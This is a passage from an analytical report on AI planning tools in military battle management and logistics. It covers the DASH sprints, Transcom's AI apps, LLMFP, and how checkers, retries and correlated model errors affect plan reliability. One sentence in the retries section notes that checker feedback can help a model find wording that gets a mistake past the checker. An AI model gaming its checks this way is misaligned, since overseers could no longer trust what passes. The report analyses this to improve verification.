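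Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, gave reporters the comparison of ten options in eight seconds with three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 400 times as many options per minute. Ohlund's figure was a sixteen-fold increase in speed. Neither official explained the difference, so the exact speed-up is unclear, but both figures are large.

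Claude added that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Clouds block infrared, so the weapon might not find its target. Breaking Defense described such errors as subtle, which makes them harder for a person to catch than absurd ones.

In the infrared example, the weapon and target were real, but the tool left out a constraint. The headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls these errors hallucinations, but a hallucination is an invented fact, such as a missile that doesn't exist. Conventional software leaves out constraints just as easily when its programmers forget a rule, so the error is not evidence that the tool used a language model.

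### One missing rule

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of viable and valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. That would mean roughly two-thirds or more of the bad recommendations had the same cause.

He didn't identify the fault, but the infrared case shows how one omission can do so much damage. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, and 22 of them send an infrared-guided weapon against a target under cloud. Of the other 78, eight fail for unrelated reasons, which leaves 70 valid. A programmer then adds one rule:

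infrared-guided weapon ∧ cloud over target → reject

The tool now has to pick a different weapon in those 22 cases. If two of the new choices fail for unrelated reasons, 20 more recommendations are valid, for a total of 90.

Errors like these are correlated, unlike the errors in the simple formula for an unverified chain. Running the tool again doesn't help, because it will make the same mistake on the same 22 targets. Generating more options doesn't help either if the tool ranks infrared weapons highly for all of them. But once somebody notices the pattern, one repair fixes every case, including future ones.

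It also means that a validity rate depends heavily on the scenario. Without the rule, the invented tool would score about 90% in clear weather, and nobody would know the rule was missing. In a week of low cloud, it might fail on most targets. Likewise, the projected figure of more than 90% describes the DASH-2 scenario, and another scenario could expose a different omission.

The infrared rule also needs two facts, the weapon's guidance type and the weather over the target. The simulation couldn't fully include weather throughout the 2025 sprints. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that DASH-3's organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH-3's higher score is therefore poor evidence that anyone had solved the infrared problem.

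Claude blamed the two-week limit, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances". A shared checker would save the teams some of that work. If each of the seven teams has to remember the infrared rule, some will forget it. Weapons specialists could instead write the rule once, in a program that screens every tool's output. The published accounts don't mention such a checker.

Screening also matters because the tools generate so many options. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and if 30% were invalid, about 90 of those would be bad. No battle manager will read 300 options, so the share of valid options at the top of the list matters far more than the overall rate, which is all the Air Force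 has published.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3 required complete courses of action. For example, a bomber might be able to approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, jamming, intelligence aircraft and attacks on air defences. The problems ranged from familiar ones, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose home base was damaged, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part.

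The best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human crews. DASH-2 might have led people to expect the opposite. There is good reason to believe the tool was better at this task, because a course of action has many parts that must fit together, including fuel, timing and routes, and software can track them all at once.

The crews worked under a severe handicap, however. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The crews had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including spreadsheets listing each missile's and jammer's chances of defeating each target. These were unclassified stand-ins for the data they use at work, so the numbers they knew by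 heart were of little use. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no electronic warfare experience. Under pressure, many forgot or misremembered the material, whereas "the computer does not forget", Ohlund said.

So an experienced crew would probably score well above 48% on a familiar mission. But 48% may be a fair estimate for a crew that suddenly has to use another service's weapons, the situation the Air Force is preparing for.

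The 97% is also the best score among seven teams, and the Air Force hasn't published the others. Luck probably accounts for part of the winner's score, as with the top plan in a Thunderforge-style search. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The usual safeguard is for a person to confirm that each machine-made plan is viable, and Claude expects this to continue for the foreseeable future. But if crews wrote valid plans only half the time on these problems, they may also struggle to spot an invalid plan from a machine. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH-2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, and the sprints could have tested how well crews check plans by adding known bad ones to the tools' output and counting how many the crews rejected.

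Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, suggested a more cautious approach at a panel covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He said the service should begin with narrow uses where operators still have a good sense of the right answer. DASH-3's drifting ship is close to the opposite of such a use.

### Data prepared by hand

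Ohlund said that before the test, the company behind the 97% tool had put the data into a standard form, reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. Breaking Defense presented this preparation as one reason the tool did so well.

Suppose, for example, that one spreadsheet lists missile ranges in nautical miles and another in kilometres. A missile with a range of 100 nautical miles appears in the second as 185, and if the software reads that as nautical miles, it will plan launches from nearly twice the missile's true range. A checker that misreads the spreadsheet the same way will approve them. Converting every range to the same unit before planning starts prevents the error.

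Translating narratives involves more judgement. A commander's intent might include "keep the tankers safe". Software needs a rule like "no tanker within 300 km of a known missile site", and somebody has to choose the 300. Once that constraint is in the data, the rest of the problem is mostly search and arithmetic, which software does well.

This was the hard step in LLM+P and its successors, where models wrote problem files that a planner could solve but that described the wrong problem. In DASH-3 the winning team finished it before timing began. The 97% therefore measures how well the tool planned from prepared inputs, and the time of under a minute excludes the hours or days of preparation. Neither figure shows how the tool would handle a newly arrived order.

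DASH-2 illustrates the problems that can arise without such preparation. Mohan said the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message or generated inaccurate results, and DefenseScoop took this as a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better. Companies also struggled to combine the data sources into a common set, and one team asked the Air Force to release the data earlier, when it invites proposals.

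Preparing data by hand is legitimate, and an air force could do much of it in advance. Missile ranges and fuel consumption change slowly, so specialists could clean those tables once and reuse them, much as experts can write a planner's domain file once. Positions, weather, remaining weapons and the commander's wishes change by the hour. Running the same tool with raw data, with only the slow-changing tables cleaned, and with everything cleaned would separate the effects of the two kinds of preparation. Without that experiment, nobody can say how much of the 97% came from the tool and how much from the people who prepared its data.

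### Who decided that a plan was valid

The Air Force's account of DASH-3 doesn't identify the judges or define "viable and tactically valid". Richards and Arrington take the phrase to mean that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Ohlund said the tools considered risk, fuel, time, force packaging (the combination of aircraft on a mission) and routing.

A program could judge most of these, but two officers might disagree about whether a risk is too high. If the judges looked mainly at fuel and timing, 97% is a strong result on the parts of planning that a program can check, but it gives a staff little evidence about the rest. The judges' enthusiasm or scepticism about AI could also have affected borderline cases if they knew which plans came from machines.

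The number of plans is also missing, so the individual percentages may be rough. A tool with 32 valid plans out of 33 scores 97%, as does one with 970 out of 1,000, but the first tool's true rate could be as low as about 84%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is compatible with the official score of 97%, which is the share of plans that passed, because Nguyen was describing how finished some of the plans were. A plan can have enough fuel and a workable route and still need an officer to fit it around other missions. Nguyen may also have been using a different company's tool.

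Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, whose tools used a fixed set of human-checked data, a well-known way to prevent them. This is encouraging, but a plan with no invented facts can still be invalid, for example because it omits a refuelling aircraft it needs.

### Three tools in a row

The 2025 sprints tested one decision at a time, with the organisers supplying the inputs. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes MASH, a May 2026 experiment in which the Air Force linked all three decisions. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. In each run, the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

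This lets errors pass from one tool to the next unless something checks the handovers. If the first tool recommends striking a decoy, the next will find a well-suited weapon, and the last will assign tankers and jammers to support the strike. The laboratory's software ensures that each tool can read the others' output, but it doesn't prevent that output from being false. The software would be a convenient place to install a rule checker, since every recommendation already passes through it.

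Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said a task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and with the tool they could complete five or six. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. The Air Force has not released a count of valid plans from MASH, so outsiders cannot tell whether linking the tools lowered quality.

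In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley also does not give the share of plans that were valid in the next sprint, in July 2026. She reports that software measured each run as it happened and showed companies and crews how the decision process had changed. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to those of war, but judges would find it harder to agree on which plans are valid, and a single percentage would mean less.

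## Moving forces: language models in front of logistics software

The DASH tools planned simulated battles, but in 2026 US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the whole US military, used AI tools during a war. More than 85% of American combat power is in the continental United States, according to the Transcom commander's Senate testimony, *Statement of General Randall Reed* (Reed, 2026). A war almost anywhere else therefore starts with a transport problem. Conventional software has tested transport plans for decades, so a language model used in this field works alongside programs that already do the arithmetic.

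### The list behind a deployment

The core of a deployment plan is a database called the time-phased force and deployment data, or TPFDD. Its definition in the Estonian term base Sõnaveeb covers the units to move, the order in which they should arrive, their routes and the details of each movement, as well as estimates of the supplies and people that travel separately from units.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Deployment and Redeployment Operations* (2018), the commander who needs the forces builds the list of what to move from the plan of operations. The units add their movement data, and the commander then validates the requirements. Even a draft list must "be transportation feasible", meaning that the available aircraft, ships and ports can deliver everything on time. According to the manual, a transport schedule doesn't prove that a list is feasible, because some units may still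 arrive too late even if Transcom makes the best possible use of its aircraft and ships.

Suppose four loads have to fly to one airfield. Ten aircraft can each make one delivery a day, but the airfield can unload only eight flights a day.

| Load | Flights needed | Ready to leave | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-handling team | 4 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Air-defence battery | 6 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| Engineers | 5 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
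| Field hospital | 5 | Day 2 | Day 3 |

If every load flies on the day it is due, the airfield has to unload 4 flights on day 1, 11 on day 2 and 5 on day 3. Day 2 is three flights over the limit. Checking only the total would miss this, because the plan needs 20 flights and the airfield can take 24 over the three days.

The staff can solve the problem by flying half the battery on day 1. But if the battery's vehicles won't be ready until day 2, no schedule works. The commander then has to accept a delay, find a second airfield or send a smaller force.

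### Feasibility checks before language models

During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, US planners began using the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A planner could edit a deployment list on a screen, test whether the available transport could deliver it, and try again. Later flow models, such as the Joint Flow and Analysis System for Transportation (JFAST), did similar work by simulating how the entries on a list would move through ports and along routes. By 1994 the process was formal enough for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to have a manual on these lists, *Crisis Action Time-Phased Force and Deployment Data Development and Deployment Execution*.

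A flow model takes a list and a fleet and estimates when everything will arrive. If anything would arrive too late, a planner changes the inputs and runs the model again. An optimiser searches for the best schedule itself, but somebody first has to express the problem mathematically.

### From a transport problem to an optimisation model

An optimisation model has unknowns, limits and an objective. In the airlift example, let x(i, d) be the number of flights that carry load i on day d. The solver has to find these numbers within the following limits:

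- Airfield: on each day, the x values of all loads add up to 8 or less.
- Delivery: over all days, each load's x values add up to the flights it needs.
- Readiness: x(i, d) = 0 on days before load i is ready.
- Deadline: x(i, d) = 0 on days after load i is due.
- Whole flights: every x(i, d) is 0, 1, 2 and so on.

If the battery is ready on day 1, the solver finds a schedule, such as 7, 8 and 5 flights. If the battery is ready only on day 2, the solver reports that none exists.

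To get the least bad schedule instead, the staff can replace the deadline with an objective. Each flight adds a penalty for every day it is late, and the solver minimises the total. If the daily penalty is 3 for a battery flight and 1 for any other flight, the solver delays three engineer flights to day 3, for a total penalty of 3. Delaying three battery flights would bring the total to 9. The solver can't determine that air defence matters three times as much as engineers, so a commander has to decide that.

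Choosing the objective also involves judgement about the enemy. A solver that always minimises cost or time will tend to send aircraft the same way every day. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), Reed calls such efficient, predictable supply chains a "self-induced vulnerability" and wants AI to randomise routes. A solver can do this, for instance by picking at random among all schedules that cost at most 10% more than the best one, but somebody has to write that into the model and accept slower deliveries.

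### LLMFP: a language model writes the problem

Few officers can write an optimisation model. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, have a language model do it. Their system, LLMFP, comes from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work. It takes a description of the problem, the relevant data and a question, all without worked examples of that type of problem, and goes through five steps:

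1. The model states the goal, the unknowns and the limits in English. The prompt tells it to consider each pair of unknowns and look for limits that nobody mentioned.
2. It describes each variable in a structured form: its type, its data source and the limits that apply to it.
3. It writes a Python program for Z3, the general-purpose solver that also checked the block-stacking plans described earlier. If the program crashes, the model writes it again, up to five times.
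4. After Z3 has solved the problem, the model puts the result into a fixed format and comments on whether it makes sense.
5. The model rates its own work in the first three steps. If it finds a mistake, it corrects that step and continues from there, for up to five rounds.

Unlike in LLM+P, the model writes the rules of the domain as well as the facts of the problem. This makes the system far easier to use on a new problem, but no expert has vetted the rules.

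#### What the tests measured

Hao and colleagues tested LLMFP on nine tasks, five of which resemble logistics. The coffee task, for example, has three suppliers, two roasteries and three cafés, and the goal is to meet demand at the lowest cost. The table shows how often the answer was optimal.

| Task | o1-preview alone | LLMFP with GPT-4o | LLMFP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee supply | 25.9% | 64.7% | 80.5% |
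| Staff rota | 47.6% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Closing factories | 4.8% | 70.7% | 48.2% |
| Dividing jobs among robots | 4.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Warehouse routes | 66.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% |

The researchers report that LLMFP averages 83.7% across all nine tasks with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude, although the individual scores they print average about a point lower. MIT News' *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* puts the best rival method at 39%, but o1-preview's nine scores average about 47%, which still leaves LLMFP with a large lead.

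Much of the gap came from wasteful plans. On the five logistics-like tasks, o1-preview met the stated requirements 68.1% of the time but found the best plan only 29.7% of the time. A wasteful plan may be fine when there are plenty of aircraft, but in the airlift example 15 flights are due by the end of day 2 and there are 16 unloading slots, so a schedule that wastes two slots delivers something late.

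o1-preview also struggled with the calculation itself. When the researchers gave it the coffee task already formulated as mathematics, its score rose only from 25.9% to 34.2%. Newer models are much stronger, and many can write and run code for a solver without a special framework. Even in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.4% on the five tasks when the researchers simply asked it to write a Z3 program, compared with 80.7% under LLMFP. LLMFP raised GPT-4o's score more, from 2.7% to 79.1%.

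#### What the self-checks caught

Removing the self-check lowered GPT-4o's average score on the five tasks from 79.1% to 57.2%. The staff rota score fell from 92.2% to 27.3%, while the robot jobs score didn't change. Removing the first step, in which the model lists the limits, cut the coffee score from 64.7% to 8.6% but raised the warehouse score from 72% to 90%.

Self-checking works best when a missing limit leads to an absurd answer. Suppose the battery is ready only on day 2 and the model leaves out the rule that the number of flights can't be negative. The solver can then schedule minus three hospital flights on day 2 and eight on day 3. The hospital gets its five flights, the airfield's total on day 2 falls from 11 to 8, and every load arrives on time. Anyone who reads "minus three flights" will reject this schedule, and a language model probably will too.

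#### The errors that remained

Some mistakes got past the self-check. On the coffee task, the language model sometimes left out the constraint that a roastery can't roast more beans than it receives. The solver then minimized cost by buying no beans. An airlift model with the same flaw could plan fuel deliveries to forward units from an airfield that never received any fuel.

On the warehouse task, the model's code sometimes replaced the supplied distance function with one that always returned 1, which made every station equally far from every other. The same error in a transport plan would make Germany and Guam equally far from the Gulf. The solver's schedule would be optimal for those false distances, and it might look ordinary.

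Other failures came from the questions themselves. One type asked why the company used a certain supplier for a certain roastery. A correct answer on the benchmark required calculating what would happen without that supplier, but the model sometimes did the opposite. Hao and colleagues admit that these questions confuse people too. GPT-4o's score rose by 24.2 percentage points when the prompt included one worked example for each type of coffee question. The airlift agent's gate wouldn't help here, because it confirms only the type of request.

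The tasks were also small. The coffee problem has about 20 unknowns, yet some staff-rota questions exceeded the solver's 15-minute limit. A deployment list with thousands of entries would need a faster solver, and probably a model that specialists had built in advance. The language model could then be limited to small edits, such as changing one capacity or adding one deadline.

### Transcom's AI tools in the war with Iran

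The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. For the first time, Transcom placed data scientists and engineers on the floor of its operations centre. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, aiming for a basic working version of each within 24 hours. The apps ran in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings military data from many sources into one interface. Maven was still new to Transcom in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025).

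Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, described two tools in detail. One went through State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as those about bases or restrictions on flying over a country. It almost certainly used a language model, since both its input and output were prose.

The other produced a morning report for Reed. It covered the previous 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows, including how many movements were late, and took about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours on this. A language model can write such a report, but a database query is more reliable for counting late arrivals. The query compares two times for each movement and will be correct every time if the records are right. A language model that does the counting itself may get a different number each time, even from the same records. Samuelson's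 description doesn't specify which method was used, and either could account for the 15 seconds.

The planning options are harder to classify. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed said that "'smart' systems of various kinds" helped the command develop options and make decisions faster during the war. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, he said that AI generates options for other commands and helps predict when weather or sea conditions will slow traffic or force a change of route. Neither article names a model or a solver, and the weather predictions may not involve a language model.

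In his Senate statement, Reed lists language models, AI agents and chatbots in one sentence and includes "optimization & distribution models" in the next, but he doesn't explain how they connect. His public remarks therefore don't show that Transcom used a language model to write transport problems for a solver, as LLMFP does. The command may have used the two separately, with people transferring results from one to the other.

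The clearest public description of generative AI used alongside established transport software comes from a vendor, Boeing (2025). Its subsidiary Tapestry Solutions works on the military software that plans how to load ships and aircraft. The company's prototypes included a help chatbot, a tool for custom reports and a "Cargo Assistant" that helps users enter and validate cargo data. The government chose eight of nine experimental capabilities for full development, with production planned for June 2026. Boeing's page gives no error rates.

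The cable tool's summary could make a calculation wrong even if no software connects the two. Suppose a country closes its airspace and the summary omits the cable reporting it. The planners keep the direct route in their transport model, but the aircraft must take a detour that stretches each round trip from 24 hours to 36. The ten aircraft then deliver fewer than seven loads a day. The solver still reports a feasible schedule, although the 15 flights due by the end of day 2 no longer fit.

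### Wrong weights and old records

A solver treats its input as true. ARTRANS, the Army's part of Transcom, estimates in its slides *Setting Conditions for a Successful Deployment* (2026) that the Army orders rail cars with about 74% accuracy because of bad movement data. ARTRANS doesn't define the percentage, but it adds that such data makes planning for ships and aircraft imprecise and would cause significant delays in a large deployment.

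Much of the data comes from unit movement officers, who often do the job on top of their main one. Many installations consider 80–90% of them not proficient. Other staff currently correct their mistakes but, according to the slides, would be too busy to do so in a large war. A planning tool that works well on corrected peacetime data could therefore perform worse in a large war, when the military would need it most.

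In the airlift example, suppose the battery received two new launchers after its officer last updated the list, and now needs eight flights instead of six. The airfield then has to unload 17 flights by the end of day 2 but can handle only 16. The solver, working from the old entry, still returns the schedule of 7, 8 and 5. Its arithmetic is correct, but the staff learns about the problem when the launchers arrive at the runway. A language model that explains the schedule would repeat the error.

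In DefenseScoop's *New Transcom commander embraces digital tools amid global challenges* (2025), Reed said of the source data in Maven that "I really don't care if it's 100 percent correct", because the experts who supply it already use and trust it. That is reasonable for a daily meeting, where somebody can point out that a figure looks old. A solver treats its inputs as correct, so data good enough for a briefing may be too poor for a schedule. By September 2026 Reed was listing scarce data and flawed synthetic data among the command's challenges and said that it was still building an authoritative data layer. He also warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms. If an enemy planted a false weight in the list, a solver would use it like any other weight.

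As a safeguard, staffs already have people validate the list before anything moves. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Transportation Regulation* (2020), Transcom helps ensure that they do. But somebody who validates thousands of entries can't weigh the vehicles. Software could at least flag a battery whose load differs sharply from the one in its last deployment, and Boeing's project already collects past load plans in a database.

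The solver can also show which entries are most important to confirm by phone. The staff increases one load at a time, reruns the schedule and notes when it fails. In the example, everything would still arrive on time if the hospital needed four more flights, but the schedule fails if the battery, the engineers or the fuel team needs two more. The staff should call those three units first.

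## How far the checks shorten the chain, and what they miss

All eight designs leave some checks to people. For example, a solver can't confirm an air-defence battery's load, so the transport staff phones the battery to check. The table shows which checks each design gives to other software and which it leaves to people.

| Case | What the language model does | What other software computes or checks | Against which specification | What stays unchecked |
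|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | Drafts the plan and revises it | Critics test every draft | Rules that experts wrote, plus the critics' data | Anything that no critic covers |
| LLM+P | Translates the request and puts the finished plan into prose | A planner finds the plan | An expert's domain file and the model's problem file | The problem file and the prose |
| Airlift agent | Sorts the request by type and writes the goal | A gate scores the type, a planner finds flights, a verifier tests them | Standing rules plus the model's own goal | The destination, deadline and priorities |
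| Model checker | Translates a written plan and its rules | A search for any sequence of events that breaks a rule | The model's translation | Whether the translation matches the plan |
| COA-GPT, GenWar Sim, Thunderforge | Drafts plans or sets up simulations | A simulator plays the plan out | The simulator's physics, data and enemy | Whether the officer meant this scenario, and whether the enemy is realistic |
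| IFPV | One model drafts the raid; another moves the defenders | A rule checker tests resources and timing; a simulator scores the raid | Written rules and a two-dimensional simulator | Altitude, deception and unexpected defences |
| DASH tools | Unknown for most tools | Unknown; judges counted valid plans afterwards | The judges' unpublished standard | Any rule that a team forgot |
| LLMFP and Transcom | LLMFP writes the whole optimisation problem; Transcom's tools summarise cables and traffic | A solver finds the best answer in LLMFP; nobody has described such a link at Transcom | The model's own constraints, in LLMFP | Missing constraints and out-of-date records |

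In four of the eight cases (LLM+P, the airlift agent, the model checker and LLMFP), a language model writes at least part of the specification. A successful check then shows only that the plan agrees with the model's reading of the order. For the airlift agent, *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier's constraints as standing rules, such as safety and resource limits, plus the specification the model has just produced. If the model writes the wrong airport, the verifier tests the flights against the wrong airport.

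### The arithmetic of a shorter chain

The numbers in this part are illustrative. In the earlier example of a ten-step plan, a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Suppose software can handle six of the steps, such as travel times, fuel and road bookings. The other four, such as reading the order and judging the risk, stay with the model.

One option is to check the six steps. If the checker catches nine errors in ten and the model repairs all of those, each step's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. The other option is to have the model translate the problem for a planner or solver, which then computes the six steps exactly.

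| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the whole plan is right |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.95¹⁰ | 0.60 |
| Six steps checked | 0.95⁴ × 0.995⁶ | 0.79 |
| Six steps computed, after a translation that is right 90% of the time | 0.95⁴ × 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Six steps computed, with a perfect translation | 0.95⁴ | 0.81 |

The translation replaces six steps that are all correct about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so it improves reliability only if it is right more often than that. To improve on the same six steps with a checker, it has to be right more than 97% of the time (0.995⁶).

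Measured translation rates fall on both sides of these thresholds. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had models write problem files from English descriptions and compared the results with reference files. On puzzles from the Planetarium benchmark, 27% of GPT-4.1-mini's files and 93% of GPT-5.5's were equivalent to the reference. On easier descriptions from a second benchmark, the shares were 84% and 100%. In the ten-step example, GPT-4.1-mini would reduce the plan's reliability to 22% at its 27% rate and raise it to 69% at its 84% rate. GPT-5.5 would raise it to 76% or 81%. Rosa and colleagues note that most of these descriptions were already close in structure to the files, so the figures would probably be lower for real orders.

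No checker or translator on the six steps can raise the plan's reliability above 81%, because the other four steps are each only 95% reliable. Once a staff has a decent checker, its time is better spent improving those four. Making the checker perfect would add two percentage points, while raising each of the four unchecked steps from 95% to 98% would add about ten, for a total of 90%.

### What an accepted plan is worth

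A checker can reject a good plan or accept a bad one. Suppose a model writes 1,000 plans, of which 600 are good. The checker wrongly rejects 5% of the good plans and wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones. It passes 570 good plans and 40 bad ones, so about 93% of the accepted plans are good.

In general, let p be the share of good drafts, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. The chance that an accepted plan is good is

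p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

False acceptances matter far more than false rejections here. If the checker never rejected a good plan, the share of accepted plans that are good would rise from 93.4% to 93.8%. Halving false acceptances would raise it to 96.6%. If only 20% of drafts were good, the same checker's accepted plans would be good 70% of the time, so a checker that works well on routine missions can be unreliable on hard ones.

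Some real checkers add almost nothing. In the model-checking experiment by Ramani and colleagues, about 58% of the test plans were valid. When GPT-4o translated the plans for the checker, 59% of those that passed were valid, so a pass was almost no evidence that a plan was valid. When GPT-5 translated them, 99.4% of those that passed were valid.

Language models acting as checkers can do just as badly. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a critic to compare each problem file with its English description, then inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand. It had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. With those error rates, if a plan had a 60% chance of being good before the check, a pass would raise that to only about 65%. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but few developers of planning tools publish these two rates, and without them a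 staff can't tell how much to trust a pass.

The false acceptance rate, a, also depends on what counts as a bad plan. A sound checker has an a of zero when measured against its own specification, but a commander wants to know whether the plan will work. If one in ten bad plans is bad only because of something the specification omits, a is at least 0.1 however good the checker's code is.

### What retries do to the number of bad plans

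A retry loop gives the model more chances to write a good plan, but it also gives the checker more chances to accept a bad one. The amount of harm depends on whether the model fails at random or keeps failing on the same missions.

Suppose the same checker reviews plans for 1,000 missions in two cases. In the first, every draft has a 60% chance of being good, whatever the mission. In the second, the model always writes good plans for 600 of the missions and never does for the other 400. The two cases would give about the same results after one round.

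| Rounds allowed | Random failures: good plans accepted | Random failures: bad plans accepted | Repeated failures: good plans accepted | Repeated failures: bad plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 40 | 570 | 40 |
| 3 | 879 | 62 | 600 | 108 |
| 10 | 934 | 66 | 600 | 261 |

If failures are random, retries are worthwhile. The loop accepts 364 more good plans and 26 more bad ones, and the share of accepted plans that are good stays at 93%. If the model keeps failing on the same missions, nearly all the extra accepted plans are bad, and after ten rounds only 70% of accepted plans are good.

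Real loops probably fall somewhere in between. On the travel requests described earlier, ten rounds solved far fewer problems than they would have if failures were random. Feedback can help the model fix a mistake, but it can also help the model find wording that gets the mistake past the checker.

With repeated failures, a plan that passes in the second round is more likely to be bad than good, because 36 bad plans pass in that round but only 28 or 29 good ones do. A staff could therefore have the software record how many rounds each plan took and show the number to the officer who reviews it. A low limit on rounds would also help, as would a checker with almost no false acceptances, since the problem disappears when there are none (a = 0).

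### When the drafter and the checker make the same mistakes

The formula works only if a is the false acceptance rate on the drafter's own mistakes. A developer who tests a checker on randomly planted errors may get a much lower rate, because the drafter's errors could be ones that the checker is more likely to miss.

If the drafter and the checker are each wrong with probability e, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the chance that the checker misses an error the drafter has made is

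a = e + ρ(1 − e)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Suppose a drafter and a checker had the same relationship, with each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 8% of the drafter's mistakes, and 99% of accepted plans would be good. With a correlation of 0.56, the checker would miss about 60% of the mistakes, and 95% of accepted plans would be good. Without the checker, 92% of plans would be good. Judging pairs of answers isn't the same as checking plans, so the numbers may not carry over, but a second model helps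 less than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

Adding more judges doesn't fix this. By the standard approximation, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4. Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07), but they were much less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

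In a small test by Rosa and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote planning files for 59 Planetarium puzzles without a worked example. All 59 eventually passed the parser, the planner, VAL and a model-based critic, but four were not equivalent to the reference.

Even a different kind of checker may share the drafter's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automatic grader. The maker of one decision model warns that it may read negation and scope too literally. Language models told to watch for this still repeated nearly all of its confident errors. One possible cause, which the study couldn't separate from the others, is that the human graders followed unwritten conventions, which are also common in military orders.

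Using one model to grade another also distorts the estimate of p. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A staff that used a strong model to grade a weaker one's plans would overestimate how often the weaker model drafts good ones and trust the accepted plans too much.

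The best argument for using conventional software as a checker is that it can't misread text in the same way a language model does. A fuel critic, for example, just multiplies distance by consumption. It loses this advantage if a language model supplies the distance.

### Errors that pass every check

Even with conventional checkers, several kinds of error pass every check.

The checks can miss false facts. In the airlift example with four loads, the solver used an old entry for the battery and produced a correct schedule for a load that no longer existed. A model can also introduce false facts. Yang and colleagues treat perception, the stage that reads weather maps and other images, as a black box that supplies correct information. If that stage misses the storm over airport 5, the planner will send the pallets there and the verifier will not detect the error.

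**Omitted constraints.** One DASH-2 tool recommended an infrared weapon under cloud, and LLMFP sometimes scheduled a roastery to roast beans it had not bought. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, a 2026 study of tasks with overlapping actions, had models translate problems into PDDL 2.1, a planning language that handles durations. The files had the right actions 99% of the time but the right dependencies between actions only 10% of the time. A planner could still solve files with missing dependencies, but its plans might skip required actions. The models made far fewer errors when they wrote the same problems for a constraint solver, which needs less extra information. A staff could therefore reduce omissions by choosing the simplest notation that can express its problem.

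The airlift agent's gate confirms only the type of request, so if the agent misreads the destination, a plan that sends pallets to the wrong airport passes both the gate and the verifier. Only someone who knows what the officer wanted can see the error.

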